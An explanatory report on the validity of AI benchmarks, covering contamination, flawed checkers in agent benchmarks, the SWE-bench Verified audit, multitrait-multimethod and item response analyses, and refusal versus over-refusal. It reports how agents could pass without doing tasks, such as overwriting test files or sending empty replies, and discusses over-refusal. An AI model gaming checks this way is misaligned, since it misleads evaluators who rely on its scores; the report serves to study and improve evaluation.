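| Measure only the construct | Used a simple answer format and gave their own model a calculator | A way to remove calculation for every model |
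| Choose representative items | Gave the writers varied starting prompts and had people check the problems | Reworded versions of the same problem |
| Acknowledge the limits of reused data | Wrote all the problems afresh | – |
| Prepare for contamination | – | Hidden items and a canary string |
| Use statistics to compare models | Built a large test set and reported standard deviations over several runs | – |
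| Analyze the errors | – | A list of error types, which other researchers later supplied |
| Justify the benchmark's validity | Compared its quality and size with those of older problem sets | An account of how such problems relate to logical reasoning in general |

Bean and colleagues suggest removing calculation from the task by letting the model answer with an expression, which the scoring program then evaluates. A model that answers "(16 − 3 − 4) × 2" would get credit for the problem about Janet's ducks even if it can't multiply, but a model that is bad at writing expressions would now lose marks for that.

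*Contamination* means that test items, or close copies of them, were in a model's training data. A *canary string* is a unique sequence of characters that a benchmark's creators put in its files so that model developers can find those files and exclude them from training data. It works only if developers look for it, and it doesn't help if someone copies the problems to another site without it.

Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is generally valid as a measure of performance on grade-school mathematics questions, that contamination has probably raised scores over time, and that readers need more guidance when someone extends the result to "logical reasoning". This verdict is sensible, but nobody could reach it by counting the checks GSM8K passes. A benchmark with newly written problems fully passes the check on reused data, but new problems offer little protection against contamination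 once their answers have been public for years.

Bean and colleagues don't expect any benchmark to satisfy every point on their checklist. They ask benchmark authors to publish their answers in an appendix and explain what they skipped. Bean and colleagues drew up the checklist from the reviewers' notes and refined it over five meetings, but did not test whether benchmarks that satisfy more of it measure anything better.

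### Keeping other skills out of the score

An evaluator who can't remove a side skill from the items can test it separately. For GSM8K, this means giving the model the arithmetic from each word problem on its own, as well as the full problem. Suppose a model solves 780 of 1,000 word problems (78%) but gets the separate arithmetic wrong for 100 of the 1,000 problems, and 10 of its 780 successes are among those 100. It then solved 770 of the 900 problems whose arithmetic it can do, or about 86%, which is a better estimate of its reasoning than 78%. A second model will get the arithmetic wrong on different problems, so a fair comparison should use only the problems whose arithmetic both models can do.

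Following a strict output format is another common side skill. Bean and colleagues found that 21.1% of benchmarks ask for structured output such as JSON, a data format that other programs can read. They recommend testing the format separately and allowing retries. The evaluator should ask again only when the scoring program can't read an answer, and should not reveal whether the answer was right. Reporting how many retries each model needed is useful because the number matters to a company whose software has to read the output, though not to someone choosing a homework tutor.

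The scoring program also needs checking, because it may miss an answer that the output contains. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that unstated assumptions about answer format had lowered measured performance by 5.3%. People can check the program by marking a sample of outputs from every model and comparing their marks with the program's. A sample from one model isn't enough, because another model may word its answers in a way the program misses.

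An evaluator can deal with memorized answers by dividing the items at random before publication and keeping one part hidden. Random division makes the two parts about equally difficult, so if a model scores 90% on the published items and 80% on the hidden ones, the ten-point difference is an estimate of how much exposure helped. However, outsiders can't check the hidden items for mistakes, and each test exposes those items to the company running the model.

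A language model that marks the answers is part of the measuring instrument. Zhu and colleagues ask for evidence that such a judge is accurate, consistent, in agreement with people and resistant to answers written to fool it. In WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on websites, the judge accepted an empty reply as correct when the expected answer was "N/A". Checking a judge only on ordinary answers may miss this kind of error, so the sample should include empty, evasive and confidently wrong answers.

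### How agents can pass without doing the task

An *agent* is a language model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. As part of the measuring instrument, the evaluator has to supply an environment for the agent to work in, such as a copy of an airline's booking system, and a checker that decides at the end whether the agent succeeded.

Zhu and colleagues set two conditions for a sound test of an agent. *Task validity* means that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the ability being tested. *Outcome validity* means that the checker reports success if and only if the agent completed the task. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven.

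In τ-bench, which tests customer service, 38% of the airline tasks are impossible on purpose, such as a request to change a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The right response is to refuse, so the checker passes an agent if the booking database is unchanged. An agent that returned only empty responses therefore passed 38% of the airline tasks and beat an agent built on GPT-4o, which had scored 35%. The tasks are reasonable, since an airline needs agents that refuse such requests, but the checker could also require the agent to tell the customer why it refused.

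Zhu and colleagues found large errors in three other benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (programming jobs) | Agents could overwrite the file that held the tests | An agent could score 100% with no job done |
| KernelBench (code for graphics processors) | The tests varied the numbers in the input but not its shape or memory layout | About 31 points too high |
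| OSWorld (computer use), browser tasks | Websites had changed, which broke 13 of 46 tasks | 28 points too low for one leading agent |

The SWE-Lancer figure shows what an agent could do, not that published scores were false. The OSWorld fault appeared after release, so even a careful check beforehand would have missed it. Zhu and colleagues recommend freezing the environment when the benchmark is released.

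The *harness* or *scaffold*, the software that gives the model its tools and passes messages back and forth, also affects the score. *Model or Scaffold?* (2026) cites a study in which one model's score on SWE-bench Verified varied by up to 30 percentage points between scaffolds. In *How to build and maintain an agentic evaluation*, a guide from the AI company Hugging Face, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that changing the harness cut an OpenAI model's accuracy on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by up to 29.9 points. The gap narrowed when the agents had more time per task, so the time limit caused much of it.

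Evaluators can treat the harness as a nuisance or as part of what they are measuring. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Akata, 2026) argues for measuring it, because users also choose what to tell an agent and how long to let it run. On the paper's four scientific tasks, the information given to the agent affected the results more than the time limit or the size of the model did. A buyer of a finished product needs the score of the whole system, while a researcher comparing models needs to hold the harness fixed and preferably repeat the comparison with several harnesses. Readers need to know the setup in both cases, but it is often hard to find out. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Ghaderi, 2026) found that none of eight papers on agent benchmarks fully identified the packaged software environment its agents ran in.

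### Testing the checker before testing the agents

A team that built a benchmark of agents as office coworkers often found, while writing tasks, that a check penalized agents for not knowing something nobody had told them. In *CoworkerBench* (2026), they count a failed check against an agent only under five conditions:

- *Knowable*: the agent could have known that the evaluator expected the behavior.
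- *Achievable*: the agent could have done it in the environment as the evaluator set it up.
- *Discriminating*: the check fails the fault it names and passes acceptable work.
- *Posed*: the situation actually arose in this run.
- *Decidable*: the saved record of the environment is enough to settle the question.

The τ-bench checker was not discriminating, since it passed an agent that had done nothing.

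Evaluators can test several of these conditions before any real agent takes part. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) describes a reference solution for each family of tasks that used only the tools an agent would have and got full marks, which shows that the task is achievable. It also reports checks that an agent that stopped at once would fail, and that each of 147 *negative controls*, or deliberately faulty attempts, failed on exactly the point it was meant to fail on. Its evaluators then ran a pilot with a model that was not in the comparison, and froze the tasks. *How to Create a Benchmark* (Steunebrink, 2026) also recommends control submissions and a pilot to validate the judge against people.

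Controls catch only the faults that somebody has thought of. Zhu and colleagues found an unanticipated fault in CVE-Bench, a benchmark of attacks on websites, because agents kept succeeding at one kind of attack in trial runs. The agents were supposed to make a website contact a forbidden server, but they could contact it directly. Blocking direct access lowered success rates by 10%. A second fault was in the check for attacks that make a database pause. The checker counted an attack as successful if the command SLEEP appeared in the database's log, even if the database had not run it, and this had inflated the results by 32.5%.

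Hugging Face's guide shows how much an evaluator can learn by building a shortcut and reading the records of each run. The task was to fit curves to the peaks in a graphene spectrum and calculate a ratio that indicates defects in the material. A script that read off the peak heights, without fitting anything, got the expected ratio in all eight tasks. It would have received full marks from a checker that looked only at the ratio, so Ghosh and colleagues added a check on the fitted values for each peak. They then looked at 13 failures by the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 11 of them the model had produced no results file, and only two involved a wrong fit, but a reader who saw only the score would have blamed the model's curve fitting. The set is too small to rank models, since it has only eight artificial spectra with three runs of each.

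Isolating the system being tested from the test data and the scoring prevents some of the shortcuts. *Automating ML for Science* (2026) kept the test data away from the agents and had a separate agent compute every score with standard code. Another agent, validated against human judgment, checked the records for attempts to game the evaluation.

Teams increasingly report how their benchmarks do on the checklist of Zhu and colleagues. *MultiVerse* (2026), which presents a tool-use benchmark, reports its developers' assessment of that benchmark and five others. They found that theirs met 28 of 33 applicable points, the highest total of the six. Self-assessment is a useful record of what the developers checked, but it is weak evidence that one benchmark is better than another, for the same reason that a count of passes would be for GSM8K.

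### Why OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, gives a model the report of a real bug or missing feature from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model has to change the code without seeing the tests. It succeeds if the changed code passes both the tests for the fix and the older tests that check that nothing else has broken. Some of the tests were unfair, so in 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 problems, with three reviewing each one, and kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified.

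In February 2026 the company stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too narrow and rejected correct solutions. One problem asks for a program to read type hints, a way of labeling data in Python. The tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem never mentions, so a working solution with any other name fails.
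- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and covered things the problem didn't ask for. One problem describes a single bug, but its tests come from a code change that fixed three.
- The other 5.1% had various faults.

The 59.4% applies to problems that were hard for o3, and the rate for the whole benchmark may differ. It still amounts to about 82 faulty problems, or 16.4% of the 500. If no model could solve those without outside information, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. Because much of the remaining room for improvement consisted of faulty problems, a reader could have wrongly attributed the slowdown to a limit of the models.

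An audit of hard problems mainly finds tests that are too strict, but tests can also be too lenient. Zhu and colleagues cite research in which incorrect fixes by agents passed the tests for 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified's problems, making 24% of the top 50 leaderboard places wrong.

Contamination made the narrow tests more misleading. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem didn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned that Django, the project being fixed, had added this parameter around version 4.1. Narrow tests like this reward memory over programming skill, because they require names that appear in the original fix but not in the problem description.

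To see how extensive this exposure was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem: GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 had up to 15 turns to draw out details. Each model could reproduce the original fix, or exact details of the problem statement, for some problems. Because GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them, OpenAI used a second model to check the strongest cases for leaks, and then people reviewed the published examples. The evidence of exposure is convincing, but OpenAI gave examples instead of a rate and didn't estimate how many points exposure added to the models' scores.

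OpenAI advised developers to use SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with fewer signs of contamination. Five months later, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of Pro's tasks were broken too.

The same fault keeps returning because people build these benchmarks by pairing tests that programmers wrote for their own project with a description written for another purpose. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, built a program that looks for tests requiring names or file paths that the description neither states nor implies. Of the 98 graded stages of work in the SWE-Milestone benchmark, 25 contained such a test. Parts of the code that depended on a hidden name or path failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts that didn't. In four other benchmarks, the fault affected a third or more of the tasks when the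 descriptions were release notes or summaries by a language model. It affected almost none when people had screened the tasks or written them for their tests.

Removing the affected tests left SWE-Milestone's ranking of agents largely unchanged. Faulty items can therefore be less of a problem for ranking agents than for claiming that an agent can do 60% of the work. This assumes the agents were equally exposed to the original code, since the ranking can also change if one agent has memorized the hidden names and another hasn't.

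*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes that every published leaderboard have an audit trail. The trail would include audit results, the hidden requirements that tests assume, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on any cleaner subset of the items. The second score is the most useful to an ordinary reader. If a model scores 80% on all 500 problems and 79% on the clean ones, the faults have little effect on that model's score, however many there are.

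### How difficult the items should be, and when to give partial credit

Benchmark builders also want items that separate the best models. Steunebrink holds that experts in the field should write or specify agent tasks, and that the tasks should have real business value, be near the limit of what current systems can do, and produce results that help diagnose failures. Having experts write the tasks helps with content validity because they know which parts of the work matter.

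Selecting only hard items can make a test fit its definition poorly. If the construct is "the ability to do an accountant's work" and most of that work is routine, a test of the hardest tenth leaves out most of the construct. An agent that scores 40% on such a test may be able to do 90% of the job. Items that every model passes don't help to rank models, so it makes sense to drop them from a ranking, but an evaluator who does so should narrow the definition to match or report the easy items separately.

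A better scoring rule sometimes makes harder items unnecessary. *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* (Hu, 2026) re-scored published runs from eight agent benchmarks and found that pass/fail marking caused much of the apparent crowding at the top. On SWE-bench Verified, neighboring agents in the top ten differ by less than the errors in its tests. On ALE-Bench, which uses programming contest problems, the contest scores separate the top ten agents. Those agents tie when the pass mark is the median human's result, even though nearly half of the runs beat that human.

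Hu proposes to score such tasks by the logarithm of the ratio between the agent's result and a dated reference result, with upper and lower limits on the score. An agent that makes a program eight times as fast as the reference gets three times the credit of one that makes it twice as fast, since log 8 = 3 log 2. The limits stop one extreme result from dominating the average.

Partial credit suits a construct that varies by degree, such as the speed of a program. It doesn't suit the airline tasks in τ-bench, where an agent that refunds the wrong customer has failed, even if it got every other step right.

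## Comparing benchmarks to check convergent and discriminant validity

An evaluator can test the expected relations in a definition, such as the one between word problems and other multi-step planning tasks. *Convergent validity* is evidence that a test agrees with other tests of the same or a similar construct. *Discriminant validity* is evidence that it agrees less with tests of different constructs. To gather this evidence, an evaluator runs many models on several benchmarks and checks which benchmarks rank the models in the same order.

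A common measure of agreement between two rankings is Spearman's rank correlation. With no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. Suppose one benchmark ranks five models 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and another ranks them 2, 1, 3, 5, 4. Four models differ by one place, so Σd² = 4 and ρ = 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Identical rankings give 1, unrelated rankings about 0, and reversed rankings −1.

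### Telling the construct from the format

Scores on two benchmarks may correlate because the benchmarks measure the same trait or because they use the same method. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) called every psychological test a "trait-method unit" because its scores depend on both the trait and the method. To separate the two influences, they proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table, the *multitrait-multimethod matrix*.

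Here is a matrix with invented numbers, for four benchmarks that test reasoning and knowledge, each by multiple choice and by free response:

| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, free response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | 0.75 | | |
| Reasoning, free response | 0.55 | 0.45 | |
| Knowledge, free response | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

By Campbell and Fiske's criteria, the correlation between benchmarks that measure the same construct in different formats, here 0.55, should be clearly above zero, and it is. It should also exceed the correlation between benchmarks that share neither construct nor format, and it does, since that correlation is 0.45. But it should also exceed the correlation between benchmarks that measure different constructs in the same format, which is 0.75, so sharing a format raises the correlation more than sharing a construct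 does. With three or more constructs, Campbell and Fiske also looked for the same pattern of relations between constructs regardless of method.

Benchmarks that share neither a construct nor a format still correlate at 0.45 here, perhaps because some models are better at everything. The correlation is 0.10 higher when benchmarks share a construct and 0.30 higher when they share a format. The 0.30 increase is a *method effect*, meaning agreement that comes from a shared format or scoring method rather than a shared construct.

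An evaluator who had run only part of this design could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion. They might have inferred from the two multiple-choice benchmarks that reasoning and knowledge are nearly the same ability, or from the two reasoning benchmarks that both had moderate support as measures of reasoning.

Campbell and Fiske found such failures throughout the psychology of their day. In a 1934 study of schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated at 0.74 with their ratings of honesty but at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. A test can also fail by correlating too strongly with tests of other traits. Three parts of a 1930s test of "social intelligence" correlated at 0.23 to 0.31 with each other and at 0.29 to 0.48 with parts of a test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think social intelligence was a separate ability.

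The classic design works for language models when suitable pairs of tests already exist, but few areas of AI evaluation have such pairs. *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023) describes giving models two established questionnaires that cover the same five personality traits. The study's criterion was that a trait's correlation across the two questionnaires should exceed its correlations with the other traits by more than 0.40 on average.

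### Adapting the method to 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks of capabilities and safety. They had to adapt the classic method, which compares a new test with one already validated, because few AI benchmarks, if any, have been validated. Benchmark creators also tend to describe their constructs vaguely, so if two reasoning benchmarks give conflicting results, one may be bad, or both may be good tests of different things. Existing benchmarks also don't cover every construct in every format.

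Desai and colleagues therefore grouped benchmarks by what each benchmark's creators said it measured and gave each group a label, such as "reasoning" or "refusal". Where they could, they used the categories from *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM). Some labels are broad. "Safety detection", for example, covers both a "content safety dataset" and a test of "safety discrimination capabilities". They then compared the average rank correlation between benchmarks that shared a label with the average between benchmarks that didn't.

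The researchers dropped eight benchmarks before the main analysis. On four, the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the possible score range, which left little difference to rank models by. On the other four, three models ranked differently than in HELM's published results because models lost marks for the format of their answers. One of these, bAbI, had instructions to reply with a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 sampled items asked for a two-step route such as "west north", and 47 models scored zero on those items. If bAbI had been kept, its rankings could have been mistaken for evidence against a shared reasoning construct.

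The remaining 48 consist of 17 capability benchmarks and 31 safety benchmarks. BBQ, a test of social bias, counts twice, once for its accuracy score and once for its bias score, so there are fewer than 48 separate sets of questions.

### Where benchmarks with the same label disagree

Capability benchmarks with the same label mostly ranked the models similarly. Safety benchmarks with the same label agreed less, with an average correlation 0.29 lower. For refusal, safety detection and bias, many pairs of benchmarks with the same label had correlations near or below zero. A developer could therefore pick a "bias benchmark" on which its model ranks well, even though the model might rank near the bottom on another benchmark with that label.

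The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem. With summarization excluded, pairs of benchmarks that shared a label had the same average correlation, to two decimal places, as pairs that didn't. For example, a reasoning benchmark correlated about as strongly with a knowledge benchmark as with another reasoning benchmark.

Safety benchmarks labeled ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly, in absolute value, with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety constructs. The average difference was only 0.04, so this is weaker evidence than the results for individual benchmarks such as BBQ.

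### One ability or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike for different reasons, so Desai and colleagues also looked at the answers to individual items. They used *item response theory*, a family of statistical models that predict each answer from the test-taker's ability and the item's difficulty. The simplest version has one parameter per item, its difficulty b, and gives each language model one ability θ:

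P(correct) = σ(θ − b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the chance of a correct answer is 50%. The chance rises to about 73% when ability is one unit above difficulty, and to about 88% when it is two units above.

To compare two benchmarks, Desai and colleagues hid 20% of the answers and fitted the formula to the rest in two ways. One version gave each language model a single ability for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They then checked how well each version predicted the hidden answers, using a measure called AUC. This is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The gain from separate abilities is

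ΔAUC = AUC(two abilities) − AUC(one ability).

A gain near zero means that one ability describes both benchmarks about as well as two abilities do. This comparison was possible for the 37 benchmarks that score each answer as right or wrong.

| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| One reasoning, one knowledge | 0.011 |
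| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

Pairs that mix a reasoning benchmark with a knowledge benchmark gain less from separate abilities than pairs of reasoning benchmarks do. If reasoning and knowledge were clearly distinct in these data, the mixed pairs would gain the most.

The two methods did not always agree. CALM, a bias benchmark, has a rank correlation of 0.57 with a benchmark on matching database records, which would suggest that the two measure something similar. But the gain from separate abilities for this pair is 0.063, about as large as the gain for refusal and over-refusal. Desai and colleagues treat neither result as decisive.

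The one-parameter formula describes most benchmarks only crudely. It assumes that every item separates strong models from weak ones equally sharply. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested that assumption on eight safety benchmarks and rejected it for all of them. Within each benchmark, sharpness varied roughly tenfold between items. The formula also assumes that a single ability underlies all the items. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) reports that one factor does not adequately explain the answers on HarmBench, a test of whether models refuse harmful requests.

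The number of models is another weakness. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, simulated benchmark data under 18,000 conditions. They found that the faster fitting methods could give unreliable rankings and item estimates when there were few models or when the models' abilities were unevenly distributed. Desai and colleagues report very narrow intervals for their gains, such as 0.060 to 0.064 for refusal with over-refusal. They calculated these by resampling items, so the intervals don't reflect how much the gains might change with a different set of 53 models.

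### Refusal and over-refusal

A model *over-refuses* when it refuses a harmless request that looks dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. Researchers built over-refusal benchmarks because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on a refusal benchmark. With both scored so that higher is better, refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, and modeling them as separate abilities gave a larger item-level gain than for any other pair of labels. The two scores are clearly separable, so neither can be used in place of the other.

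It is less certain that refusal and over-refusal scores reflect two separate traits. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested 192 models and used the 134 with complete scores to look for common factors behind the eight benchmarks. Refusal and over-refusal fell at opposite ends of one factor, which they call refusal strictness. Two refusal benchmarks, HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, correlated at 0.89 with each other and at between −0.67 and −0.77 with OR-Bench-Hard, an over-refusal benchmark. A single tendency to refuse would produce this pattern, because it would raise scores on one kind of benchmark and lower them on the other.

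The one-parameter formula can't represent such a tendency, because a higher θ always raises the predicted chance of success on both benchmarks. The formula therefore needs a separate ability for each benchmark, even if a single trait determines both scores. Desai and colleagues recognized this problem when they compared privacy and unsafe-behavior benchmarks with capability benchmarks, and reversed the scores first to deal with it. They don't mention doing this for refusal and over-refusal, so the gain of 0.062 may partly reflect the opposite directions of the scores.

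A developer needs both scores in either case, because a model can do well on refusal alone by refusing every request and on over-refusal alone by refusing none.

### How much of the agreement comes from format

Desai and colleagues tested for method effects among the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. They sorted the benchmarks into three formats: multiple choice, free response marked by exact match, and free response marked by a language-model judge. They then predicted the correlation between each pair from whether the two benchmarks shared a label and whether they shared a format. Each benchmark appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Desai and colleagues therefore used a partial Mantel test, which shuffles the benchmarks to estimate how often chance would produce such a result.

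The coefficient was 0.275 for a shared format and 0.138 for a shared construct, so format was the stronger predictor of agreement. When format was reduced to two categories, benchmarks with a language-model judge and all others, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for construct fell to −0.058.

The second result is less impressive than it looks, because the benchmarks marked by a judge are almost the same ones that test refusal. Of the ten refusal benchmarks in the final 48, nine use a language-model judge, while none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks does. The coefficient of 0.526 may therefore mostly reflect a difference in how refusal and capability benchmarks rank models. The three-format comparison has the same problem, but less severely, because the reasoning benchmarks include both multiple choice and exact match. Desai and colleagues got nearly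 the same results when they replaced their default judge with another, but that check can't separate the effect of format from the effect of construct.

SG-Bench includes a task in which prompts try to make models ignore their safety training, and a multiple-choice task. The multiple-choice task is more informative because it is the only refusal benchmark scored without a judge. Its scores grouped with those of other multiple-choice benchmarks, not with those of the free-response refusal tests.

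The bias benchmarks come closer to Campbell and Fiske's design, because several report separate scores for gender and race. If "gender bias" were a consistent construct, the gender scores from two benchmarks should correlate more strongly than the gender and race scores from one. Instead, the average correlation between scores for different groups on the same benchmark was 0.72 higher than between scores for the same group on different benchmarks. This is the study's best evidence that benchmark design matters. It doesn't show that format alone is responsible, because the benchmarks also define bias differently. For example, one measures stereotypes in answers to questions, and another measures unequal decisions about people.

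Scoring methods may also have affected the factors that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found. The four benchmarks on their refusal factor all use language-model judges. The two on the factor they call contextual harm are the only ones in the study scored by string matching, in which a program looks for set phrases in the reply. One of those two, AdvBench, tests refusal of harmful requests, as does HarmBench, which is on the refusal factor. The two benchmarks on the remaining factor, truthfulness, use other kinds of trained scoring program. The factors may reflect real differences in behavior, but they also match the scoring methods exactly, and eight benchmarks are too few to separate the two explanations. An easy test would be to score the replies to AdvBench again with HarmBench's judge. If AdvBench then moved to the refusal factor, the scoring method was what had separated it from HarmBench.

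### What BBQ accuracy measures

*BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2022) was designed to test whether models rely on social stereotypes when they answer questions. Its more than 58,000 multiple-choice questions come from 325 templates, each based on a documented stereotype. One template describes a book club whose organizers are 78 and 22 years old, and asks who was forgetful. Nothing in the text indicates who was, so the right answer is "unknown". A longer version adds that the 22-year-old could not remember some members' names, which makes the 22-year-old the right answer.

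A model that picks the 78-year-old in the longer version may be relying on a stereotype about age, or it may have lost track of who did what. Both count equally against its accuracy. BBQ's separate bias score distinguishes between kinds of error. *PakBBQ* (2025), which presents a culturally adapted version of the benchmark, gives the formula. For questions whose right answer is "unknown", it amounts to

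bias = (1 − accuracy) × (2 × B/N − 1),

where N is the number of answers that name a person and B is the number of those that fit the stereotype.

Suppose two models each answer 80 of 100 such questions correctly and name a person in the other 20. If the first model follows the stereotype all 20 times, its bias score is 0.2 × (2 × 20/20 − 1) = 0.2. If the second follows it 10 times and goes against it 10 times, its score is 0.2 × (2 × 10/20 − 1) = 0. The models have the same accuracy, but only the first shows a consistent bias.

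Desai and colleagues suspected that BBQ accuracy mainly reflects reasoning, as an earlier analysis had suggested. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), Burnell, Hao and colleagues looked for common factors in the scores of 29 models on 27 tasks. They found that BBQ was more closely tied to their reasoning factor than GSM8K was.

To test such suspicions, Desai and colleagues used a *relabeling statistic*:

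R = (average |ρ| with benchmarks of the proposed construct) − (average |ρ| with benchmarks of the current construct).

The bars denote absolute values, because a strong negative correlation also shows that two benchmarks are related. If a benchmark's average absolute correlation were 0.50 with reasoning benchmarks and 0.35 with other bias benchmarks, R would be 0.15. A positive R supports the new label. The interval for R comes from repeatedly resampling whole model families, because two sizes of the same model are not independent evidence.

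For BBQ accuracy, R was 0.15, with a 95% interval of 0.07 to 0.23. The result held both among models released before October 2024 and among later ones. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the American research institute Ai2, provides separate support. It analyzed the answers of 100 open models on 16 benchmarks and found two main abilities, which it named general reasoning and safety. BBQ scores correlated at 0.85 with general reasoning and at −0.06 with safety.

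Desai and colleagues tested whether OR-Bench, an over-refusal benchmark, belonged with reasoning, knowledge or comprehension. All three values of R were clearly negative, between −0.62 and −0.52, so the original label fitted much better. This result shows that the method does not move every safety benchmark toward capability. When they divided the models by release date, R was still negative in both halves, at −0.38 and −0.36, but with so few models the intervals no longer excluded zero.

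R is less informative for BBQ because bias benchmarks correlate weakly with one another. A bias benchmark will therefore have a low average correlation with the rest of its group even if it measures one kind of bias well. Reasoning benchmarks correlate much more strongly with one another, which makes a positive R easier to get. Reasoning and knowledge were also inseparable in these data, so it may be more accurate to say that BBQ accuracy tracks "general ability" than "reasoning".

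A correlation across models also depends on how those models differ. If developers have trained nearly all of them to avoid obvious stereotypes, the remaining differences in BBQ accuracy will come mostly from ability. A strongly biased model could still score badly, so BBQ accuracy may help identify one, but it is a poor way to rank ordinary models by bias.

Desai and colleagues checked 11 model releases from April 2025 to March 2026 and found that BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark reported for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one of two for Claude Opus 4.6. When a new model scores higher, readers may conclude that the developer has reduced bias, but the model may only have become better at understanding the questions. It would help readers tell these apart if developers also published the bias score, which they can calculate from the answers they already have.

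DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias benchmark, was closer to knowledge (R = 0.14, with an interval of 0.05 to 0.24). It gives models details such as a person's age, education, race and gender, asks them to predict whether the person earns more than $50,000, and compares the predictions across groups. Its correlation with knowledge was negative. Desai and colleagues suggest that a model that knows more about real inequality may predict larger gaps and so get a worse fairness score. If they are right, a developer could improve this score by making the model less informed.

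### What weak and strong correlations can mean

Borsboom's objection that correlations are never enough applies here too, because reasoning and knowledge may be distinct in language models but improve together as developers build better ones. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove the effect of a general ability that could raise both, and they suggest doing so in future work. Other researchers have fitted statistical models with several abilities and examined the role of model size.

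General ability can explain why reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate, but not why two reasoning benchmarks correlate no more strongly than a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark. If reasoning is a distinct construct, the two reasoning benchmarks should have the higher correlation, as they did by 0.10 in the invented matrix. The difference may be too small to detect with 17 capability benchmarks. The "reasoning" label may also be too broad, since it covers competition mathematics, legal arguments, everyday common sense and matching database records.

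The way Desai and colleagues ran the benchmarks could also have hidden a difference between reasoning and knowledge. They capped replies to multiple-choice questions at five tokens, so a model that normally writes out its working could not do so and may have had to rely more on recall. Repeating the comparison with long replies and the leading models of late 2026 would show whether reasoning and knowledge are still inseparable.

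Weak correlations are just as ambiguous, because some constructs have parts that need not go together. Desai and colleagues give the example of the APGAR score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies. It adds up ratings of five things, including heart rate, breathing and muscle tone. A baby can do well on one and badly on another, but the total is still useful because all five matter to the baby's condition. Wallach and colleagues' count of demeaning text is similar. A model may often compare people to animals but never to objects, and a low correlation between the two counts would not make either of them wrong. For such constructs, evaluators have to judge from the definition whether the parts belong together.

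Benchmarks can also give conflicting results because their creators mean different things by the same word. Most bias benchmarks penalize a model for treating social groups differently. One in the study also rewards "difference awareness", the ability to treat groups differently when the situation calls for it. A model that ignores group differences could do well on the first kind of benchmark and badly on this one, even if every item in both is sound. The test conditions may have increased the conflict, because models were instructed to ignore protected characteristics such as race on the difference-awareness benchmark, which rewards taking them into account when they are relevant.

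*Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) goes further and calls cross-benchmark validity "ill-posed" for safety, because the benchmarks cover different kinds of harm. This is a reasonable defense of a benchmark that measures one specific harm, but not of one whose creators present it as a measure of "safety" in general, or of a leaderboard that averages several benchmarks into one safety score. If the benchmarks have too little in common to be compared, a high average does not show that a model is safe in any single respect.

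Desai and colleagues therefore do not treat weak agreement among safety benchmarks as proof that the benchmarks are badly made. Their results are more useful for identifying which benchmarks to examine closely. After finding a surprising correlation involving BBQ, they went back to its questions, which explained the correlation by showing how poor reasoning would lower the score.

### Checking a new benchmark without repeating the whole study

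The study took about 1,050 hours of computing on Nvidia H200 chips, too much for many academic groups. Desai and colleagues have released the models' outputs and scores, including the scores on each item, so the creators of a new benchmark don't have to run the other benchmarks themselves. They can run their own benchmark on some of the same 53 models, 43 of which are open, and compare the results with the released scores.

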